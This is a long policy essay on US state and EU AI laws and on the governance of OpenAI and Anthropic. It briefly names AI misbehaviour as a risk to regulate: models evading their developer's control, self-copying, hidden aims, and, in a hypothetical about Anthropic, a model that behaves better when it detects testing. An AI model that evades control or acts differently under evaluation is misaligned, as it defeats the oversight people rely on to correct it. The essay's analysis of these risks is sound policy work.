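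Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Businesses objected mainly to the risk management programmes and impact assessments (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The legislature delayed the act's start from February to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Lawmakers introduced a replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

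The replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Software materially influences a consequential decision |
| Who has duties | Developers and businesses that use their systems | The same, but developers only if they market or configure software for such decisions |
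| Harm | Algorithmic discrimination | An adverse outcome, such as a rejection, whatever the reason |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data and human review |
| Penalty | Up to $20,000 per violation | Up to $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to fix it |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2027 |

The new act does not require anyone to prevent discrimination or look for it. A rejected applicant learns what part the software played in her case and can ask for a review by someone with the authority to overrule it, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". But nobody has to count how many women and men the software rejects. The yearly impact assessment under the 2024 act would have been the natural place to do that.

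The new act's liability rules, however, help victims. They state that both developers and employers can be liable under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, and that courts must divide the fault between them. They also void contract clauses that would make one pay for the other's discrimination, which gives developers a financial reason to test for bias.

Enforcement of the new duties may be limited. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of a full-time job.

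Disputes over Colorado's AI laws have continued since the repeal. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that in October 2026 technology companies, banks and other businesses asked the attorney general to reconsider his proposed rules for applying the new act, partly because they would have so little time to comply. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in a July proposal, two months after the state repealed it.

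The administration's reason, given in an executive order of December 2025, was that such a ban might force models to give false answers to avoid different results for protected groups. Developers can overcorrect, as the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues suggest. But the 2024 act protected people of every race, so it would have covered bias against White applicants too.

### California's vetoed bill and the three laws that followed

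California's first attempt at a catastrophe law, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, focused on the model itself rather than its use. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent harms such as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and damage of at least $500 million from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

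Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Many structural critics could share this objection. He also thought that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

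Exactly a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which still ignores how people use a model but asks much less of developers. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

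- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition puts loss of control into state law, with a threshold far below extinction. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use it almost word for word.

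| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has duties | Developers of such models | Developers of such models; most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
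| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duty | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | The same, but report within 72 hours | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
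| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists that version's maximum fines as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments, which became law in March 2026, removed the rule on release, the act's strictest, and cut the fines to a tenth.

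All three laws now rely on safety frameworks, which used to be voluntary. A large developer must publish a framework, and the state can fine it for not following what it published, so quietly dropping a promised safeguard would be illegal. But the developer still decides which results count as dangerous and what to do about them, so one that promises little can comply easily. A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

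The Illinois audits should make it harder for developers to break these promises unnoticed. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from transparency to verification. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework and a dangerous model could still pass. Auditors will also see less than embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. None of the three laws forbids training any kind of model, unlike the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that some members of Congress have proposed.

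The public will learn little from the incident reports. All three states exempt them from freedom of information laws and plan to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Supporters, opponents and structural critics

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation or that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 the following year.

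New York had the most expensive fight. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $7.6 million against him, while a group with $20 million from Anthropic spent money to support him. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, also reports that a coalition of 55 organisations had backed the act, with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools. People with different worries about AI can evidently support the same catastrophe law.

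By May 2026 little resistance remained in Illinois, where SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

The catastrophe laws probably met less resistance than Colorado's 2024 act because they affect so few companies. The preamble to SB 53 notes that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Colorado's act would have given new duties to many of the state's employers, banks, landlords and insurers, who have far more allies in a state legislature than a few AI companies do.

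This also bears on the distraction charge. Colorado's act met complaints about compliance costs and a lawsuit from an AI company, neither of which had much to do with extinction. Illinois has passed laws against both discrimination and catastrophe. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has also forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, under an amendment listed as HB 3773 in the AI Law Tracker. One state proves little, but in Illinois passing one kind of law evidently did not prevent legislators from passing the other.

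Structural critics can still fairly say that the catastrophe laws are too narrow. The state laws only require frameworks to cover catastrophic risks, so they leave the gap on discrimination that Silva found in most voluntary frameworks. They also do not address the labour conditions or data theft that Gebru and colleagues objected to in 2023, or require developers to publish their training data.

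The same limit applies to whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reveal a danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. If such an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This partly meets what employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for in 2024. The protection would not have helped Timnit Gebru in 2020, because her paper was not about catastrophic risk. It also does not cover a contractor's staff, such as the labellers at Sama.

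Two smaller provisions do address concentration of power. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers outside the big companies access to hardware. Three of the group's 14 members must represent labour organisations. The plan goes ahead only if the state budget pays for it. New York and Illinois require large developers to name their owners. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded one must list only those with 50% or more, so the rule will reveal much less about a developer once it goes public.

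### A worked example

Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model and had revenue of $2 billion last year, which puts it above both thresholds in all three states. In March 2027 it sells a hiring assistant built on this model to an employer in Denver. A thousand women and a thousand men apply, and the software rejects 600 of the women and 300 of the men.

The catastrophe laws do not apply, for several independent reasons. Nobody has died or suffered a serious injury. Lost wages are not damage to property in the usual sense, so even a billion dollars of them would probably not count. Two thousand separate decisions would be hard to treat as a single incident. The model has not helped to make a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped anyone's control. A framework that never mentioned hiring would still comply with all three laws.

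Colorado's 2026 act does apply. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software and send an explanation to each of the 900 people it rejected. If it sends none, the fine could in theory reach $18 million, because Colorado's consumer protection law allows up to $20,000 per violation and counts each consumer separately. In practice, the employer would usually have 60 days to send the explanations and avoid a fine. The fine would be the same if the software had rejected equal numbers of men and women, because the violation is failing to send the explanations.

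Older laws determine whether the rejections themselves are illegal. Since 1978, federal agencies have used a rule of thumb that it is generally evidence of discrimination if an employer accepts one group at less than 0.8 times the rate of another. Here the employer accepted 40% of the women and 70% of the men, a ratio of 0.57.

Rejecting one group at twice the rate of another does not always fail this test. If the software had rejected 10% of the women and 5% of the men, the ratio would be 90/95, or about 0.95. In general, if the software rejects a share r of the men and 2r of the women, the ratio is

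(1 − 2r) / (1 − r)

This falls below 0.8 only when r is more than one in six. A smaller gap can still be evidence if there are enough applicants to rule out chance.

The employer can still defend a ratio of 0.57 by arguing that the software measures something the job requires, and the women can answer that a less discriminatory method would have worked as well. The women might have to sue at their own expense, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. If a Colorado court awarded them $1 million and found the developer 30% at fault, the developer's share would be $300,000.

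If the employer had instead pasted the applications into an ordinary chatbot whose terms of use forbid hiring decisions, it would probably still owe the applicants their notices. But the developer would have no duties under the 2026 act and no liability under its rules on discrimination, because it had not sold, advertised or configured the chatbot for hiring. A frontier developer can therefore avoid most of Colorado's law by adding a sentence to its terms of use, as long as it doesn't also market the model to employers.

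If someone uses the same model in an attack that causes $1.2 billion in damage, whether the catastrophe laws apply depends heavily on the kind of attack.

| What happens | Do the three catastrophe laws cover it? |
|---|---|
| The model gives expert help with a chemical weapon, which does $1.2 billion in damage | Yes |
| The model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, with the same damage | Yes |
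| Human hackers direct the cyberattack themselves and use the model as an assistant | Probably not, unless the model evaded somebody's control |
| The attack destroys $400 million in property and lowers the victim's share price by $800 million | No, because lost share value does not count |

The laws exclude attacks that humans direct, which is surprising because a victim loses the same amount whoever is in charge. One defense is that skilled hackers have many tools and might have succeeded without the model. But the rule for weapons doesn't reflect that reasoning, since expert help from a model is enough for the harm to count.

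If the laws do cover the attack, the developer must report it to California within 15 days and, if the model operates in New York and Illinois, to those states within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must warn the relevant authority within 24 hours. A developer that reported to none of the three states would be fined at most $3 million if this were its first violation in each, or 0.25% of the damage. A developer that reported on time and followed its own framework would pay no penalty. The victims could still sue it for negligence, because the three laws leave other legal remedies in place. SB 1047 would have made their case easier by writing the duty of reasonable care into law.

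A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents if its model is above the compute threshold, but the main fines apply only to large developers.

### Both models in one European law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains both approaches. Like Colorado's 2024 act, its rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. Software that filters job applications is on the high-risk list, along with many systems used in education, credit, policing and border control. The developer of such software must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. An employer that uses it must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to supervise it and tell workers about it.

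The rules for general-purpose models depend on the model, as California's do. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, keep it secure, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the example, 3% would be $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

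An employer in Munich using the same hiring assistant would be covered by the high-risk rules, but these have not taken effect. They were due in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. More than a hundred civil society organisations had opposed the wider package as a rollback of fundamental rights. The employer must still obey the EU's older equality laws, which forbid indirect discrimination in hiring, but until the high-risk rules apply, applicants who suspect the software of discriminating will find it harder to get evidence.

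How the rules for general-purpose models treat discrimination matters more because of the delay. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, and its preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination as well as models that copy themselves. The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the Code in several drafts, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups.

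The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights had moved to a second list of risks that developers only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the Act required developers to address these risks and the Code was making this optional.

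The best argument for the shorter list is that, under the Act, systemic risks are specific to the most capable models. A weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one, so the rules for high-risk uses seem better suited to discrimination. But those rules mainly bind whoever builds or uses the hiring software, while the bias may come from the general-purpose model underneath, which only its developer can retrain. The rules will also not be in force for at least 16 months after August 2026.

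The final Code, published in July 2025, was a compromise that favoured the existential side. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks in five areas, one of which is fundamental rights. The developer of the hiring assistant would therefore have to test whether its model could help hackers, but could decide after an initial review that discrimination was not a systemic risk and needed no full assessment.

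Fundamental rights kept a firmer place in the rules on incidents. The Act counts a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, and the Code gives developers up to 15 days to report one connected with their model. If a court found that a model had caused illegal discrimination against thousands of applicants, its developer might well have to report this to the Commission, whereas California would not require a report.

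OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, while Meta refused to sign it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with systemic risks, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Nine months later it sued Colorado over the duty to prevent discrimination.

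## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

California, New York and Illinois leave developers to decide which test results are too dangerous, so it matters who makes that decision inside the company. Both kinds of critic want to weaken investors' influence over it. Those who use the existential framing say somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous model even when stopping costs billions of dollars, while those who use the structural framing say the people affected by the technology should have a say. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted unusual legal structures to limit what investors can demand, though OpenAI's first one failed within a week of its first serious test.

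### OpenAI's first structure and November 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the compute OpenAI needed, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors.

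The nonprofit's board controlled this company. Investors could profit only up to a cap, which was 100 times their investment for the first investors. One of them who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. Most directors could not own a stake in the company, and their duty was to the mission, not to investors.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had committed roughly $13 billion to OpenAI and offered to hire them all. The employees also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four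 directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's directors kept their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff might have left if they had insisted on using it. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left the board, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

The episode is limited evidence of how employees would respond if a board dismissed a chief executive over safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about the safety of OpenAI's products. Directors who could show employees a specific danger might persuade more of them to stay. Still, anyone who relies on a board to stop a profitable model has to consider what happens if the employees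 side with the chief executive.

### Two campaigns against the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The company would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would own shares in it. Investors were pushing for the change. Those who had joined a $6.6 billion funding round that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

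OpenAI is a Delaware corporation based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Two groups of critics therefore appealed to these attorneys general, for very different reasons.

The signatories of "Not For Private Gain", an open letter published in April 2025, included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They argued that OpenAI's founders had created a nonprofit to keep a potentially dangerous technology out of the hands of people with a duty to make money from it. They also argued that the nonprofit carried out its mission by controlling the company, so no price could compensate for losing that control. The nonprofit could use the money to fund medical research, for example, but could no longer stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

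The letter listed safeguards that the plan would weaken or remove, including the profit caps, the independence of the board and a duty to humanity that the attorneys general could enforce. OpenAI had also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The signatories asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge.

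EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 Californian charities, foundations and labour groups, was more concerned with who owned OpenAI's wealth. In letters to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, it argued that OpenAI had grown as a charity, with a charity's legal advantages, so its assets belonged to the public. It asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI was protecting those assets, and to make sure their full value went to charities independent of the company.

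A good precedent is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. When it became a commercial company in the 1990s, the state required it to hand over the value it had built up, and two new health foundations received more than $3 billion.

The two campaigns could support each other as long as the question was whether to block OpenAI's plan. But selling the company at a full and fair price would have given EyesOnOpenAI much of what it wanted, and would have been the worst outcome for "Not For Private Gain". A nonprofit that kept control but never gave money away might satisfy someone worried about extinction, but Californians would see no benefit from assets they were supposed to own.

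### The agreement of October 2025

In May 2025, about two weeks after "Not For Private Gain" was published, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The attorneys general's power to go to court probably mattered more than any letter, but both campaigns had given them reasons to use it.

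OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The restructuring removed the profit caps and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had 47%. The foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

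The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security, these directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or halt its release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

| | "Not For Private Gain" | EyesOnOpenAI |
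|---|---|---|
| What the public might lose | Control over a dangerous technology | Charitable assets |
| Main demand | The nonprofit keeps control and the existing safeguards | An investigation, and the full value of the assets for independent charities |
| What it got | Control of appointments, a mission-only rule on safety and a committee that can halt a release | A foundation with a 26% stake and a promise to spend $25 billion |
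| What it did not get | Profit caps and a clearly independent board | A charity independent of OpenAI |

The foundation board's lack of independence from the company disappointed both. When the agreement took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The agreement gives the foundation a year to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board, which still allows a large overlap. Directors who had just approved a product for the company would have to judge, for the foundation, whether they had been right.

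The foundation is now one of the richest charities in the world on paper. But its wealth is mainly OpenAI shares, so it too gains when the company grows. It has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, but OpenAI gave no deadline when it announced the commitment. A charity in Oakland that helps people who have lost their jobs could reasonably have hoped for a different commitment.

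Musk, who owned the competitor xAI, challenged the change in court. He had sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its original mission, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI refused. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general remain the most important outside check on OpenAI's promises. OpenAI has since postponed its own initial public offering, so its structure has not yet faced complaints from public shareholders.

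### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, never had a nonprofit parent. It is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's directors must balance this purpose against the interests of shareholders and of people affected by the company.

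That duty is hard to enforce. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over it, so a data worker whom the company had harmed could not. In a large listed company, the shareholders who sue need shares worth at least $2 million. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the "real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

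Anthropic relies on two special shares, neither of which entitles its holder to any of the company's money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, and a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders will hold the other.

| | Trust's share (Class T) | Founders' share (Class F) |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes it | Up to five trustees without a financial stake | Seven founders, by majority |
| Directors | Elects and removes a majority of the board | In practice elects the rest |
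| Other shareholder votes | None in general | 50.1% |
| How it ends | No expiry date | When fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had four members in October 2026, with one seat empty. They were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), reports that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Shareholders and the public have no vote.

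The founders' share is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the share is meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders. Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it. If three founders remain, two will be enough. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority cannot agree, the share follows the ordinary shareholders' vote. New shares cannot dilute it, and a founder can give away 98% of their own stock and still have a say in how the founders vote the share.

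Unequal voting shares are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. But most founders who control a company this way do not also let an outside body choose a majority of the board.

### How the trust could lose its power

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a failsafe built into the trust that Anthropic announced that year. A supermajority of shareholders could override the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time as the technology became more powerful.

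Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check its exact terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) warned that the failsafe might leave the trustees with little real power. It also reported that Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, held no voting shares and would not count towards the supermajority. That limited the two companies' influence, but it also meant that fewer people had to agree to reach the supermajority. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* was more reassuring. It read an earlier version of the company's charter as protecting the trust's share for as long as the trust wanted to keep it. Both could be right, because the trust agreement could contain a rule that the charter lacked. In October 2026 loops was still asking Anthropic to publish that agreement.

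After the October filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Anthropic is creating a class of stock, Class E, that gives employees other than the founders a vote on certain limited matters.

Requiring the employees' consent is better than letting the founders act alone, because many Anthropic employees joined out of concern about AI risk and might refuse. But they also own shares and work for the founders. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the directors who were supposed to supervise him.

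If the founders leave, the trust becomes more powerful, since nobody else will hold a guaranteed majority of ordinary votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic plans for directors to serve three-year terms after the founders leave, with about a third of the board up for election each year. A new owner would then need longer to replace the directors whom ordinary shareholders elect.

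### A vote to delay a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model it expects to earn $1 billion a month. Its safety staff find that the model behaves noticeably better when it can tell they are testing it, and they ask for a six-month delay. The delay would cost Anthropic about $6 billion in revenue, and perhaps much more if customers moved to OpenAI.

Anthropic's executives make the first decision, and the trustees do not approve individual products. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly, through the directors it elects.

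If the executives choose to delay and the board supports them, shareholders can do very little. Even if every ordinary shareholder voted for a resolution demanding release, they would have 49.9% of the votes against the founders' 50.1%. If the founders were evenly split, their share would follow the ordinary votes and the resolution would pass, but the directors could still ignore it, because such resolutions are normally only advisory. Shareholders could not replace a majority of the directors, because the trust elects them. They could sell their shares, and some might sue, but the directors could answer that they had weighed profit against the public purpose, as the law requires.

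Suppose the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to release the model and the safety staff appeal to the board. The trust elects four of the seven directors on a full board. If those four favour a delay, they win 4 to 3.

But loops reported that in early October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was empty. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held the other three. The remaining directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the trust's three directors had voted for a delay and the others against it, they would have tied 3 to 3. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have released the model. The trust could have reversed the result by filling the empty seat.

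If the trustees disagreed with the directors they elected, they could replace those directors with others who could order the delay. This might take weeks, and a model can reach millions of people within a day. The trust also has a right to advance notice of some events, and *loops* gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. That notice would help only if it came early enough.

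| Who wants the delay | Who wants to release | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and board | Ordinary shareholders | Delay |
| All four of the trust's directors | The other three directors | Delay |
| Three of the trust's directors, with one seat empty | The other three directors, including the chief executive | Release, under the October 2026 charter |
| Trustees | A majority of the board | Release, unless the trust replaces directors in time |
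| Trustees and their directors | Founders and employees | Release, if they overrule the trust |
| Users, data workers or the public | Everyone above | Release, unless a law forbids it |

OpenAI can delay a release in fewer steps than Anthropic, because its foundation's safety committee can halt one even if the company's board wants to go ahead. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger for decisions that must be made within days. However, the foundation's board chooses the members of OpenAI's committee, and most of that board's members are also directors of the company.

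### Whether this satisfies either framing

Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI has good reason to favor protecting a developer's board from shareholders. Without that protection, a board that gave up $6 billion to examine a suspicious model could expect investors to try to replace it, though at Anthropic they would almost certainly fail.

The structure protects a decision to stop, but it doesn't make one likely. Anthropic's founders still have a lot of money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, and his other figures imply a total of about 17 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports, each founder's shares would be worth roughly $21 billion. They have promised to give away 80%, which would leave each with about $4 billion. They may also want to win for other reasons, such as the belief that a competitor would be less careful.

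Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic must use AI to speed up its AI research or lose to its rivals. He also concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

The trustees have no shares to protect, so they are best placed in the structure to insist on an expensive delay. It is less certain that they would recognise the need for one. Two early trustees with experience of AI safety, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had left by 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the present trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". A former central banker may be very good at resisting pressure for a quick profit, but he would still depend on others, mostly Anthropic employees, to explain why a test result was alarming.

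People who use the structural framing object mainly that so few people hold the power and that nobody affected by their decisions chose them. At Anthropic, seven founders control most shareholder votes, and up to five trustees choose most of the board and their own successors. Benjamin Mann, who has worked there since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, has no part in the founders' share, Wise notes, so even an insider can be left out. The people who label data or lose work to Claude have no representative. Giving control to founders instead of investors does not help them, and it leaves power with a smaller group.

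A defender could reply that ordinary shareholders do not represent the public either. They get one vote per share, so the largest investors would have the most say, and many of them would want faster growth. This is a good argument against shareholder control, but it does little to justify giving control to the founders. Anthropic could reserve seats on the trust for data workers, or let an outside body choose some of the trustees, without giving investors any more power.

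The existential and structural concerns conflict less if we distinguish the power to stop a model from the power to decide what it is for. An existential critic mostly needs someone to be able to stop a model, while a structural critic has more to fear from the power to decide its purpose, because whoever has that power also decides whom the technology serves. Some theories of power concentration also treat control of AI by a small group as a catastrophe in itself. OpenAI's safety committee can only stop or change a model. People who abused that power could keep a useful product off the market, which might do real harm, but they could not use the product to dominate anyone. Anthropic's founders have both powers, because they run the company and also control the ordinary votes.

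A body that could only halt a release would therefore be easier for structural critics to accept, and it could include people they trust. A union representative or a civil rights lawyer might vote to halt a discriminatory model as well as one with hidden aims. But halting a release doesn't stop a company from using a model internally. If the danger comes from a model that helps to build its successor, the body would also need authority over training and internal use. Neither company has given such authority to anyone outside its leadership and the bodies described here.

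## Three accounts of how AI concentrates power

Three texts from the first half of 2025 argue that AI can give its owners, or the governments that buy it, lasting power over everyone else, but they explain this differently. The AI Now Institute starts with the few firms that own what everyone else needs to build and sell AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, starts with rulers' need for soldiers and officials to obey them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues start with institutions, which they think serve people mainly because they depend on people's work.

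### Control of the market

Around 2012 it became clear that existing algorithms worked much better with more data and compute. The largest technology companies already had plenty of both and could afford to hire the researchers. In the AI Now Institute's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and West argue that the "bigger-is-better" approach to AI took hold partly because it suited these companies.

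A newcomer can still train a good model, but it usually has to rent computers from a large company and reach customers through that company's products. OpenAI relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. When the US government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it, evidently because even the maker of ChatGPT wanted a better way to reach users. Cloud companies also add AI features to software that businesses already depend on, then raise the price.

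Market power becomes power over people when employers, shops and government agencies use these products on people who can't refuse. Brennan and colleagues write that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". One example they give is surveillance pricing, where a company uses personal data to set a different price for each customer. A shopper may never learn that someone else paid less. This argument doesn't depend on AI being very capable, since an inaccurate system can still deny someone a benefit.

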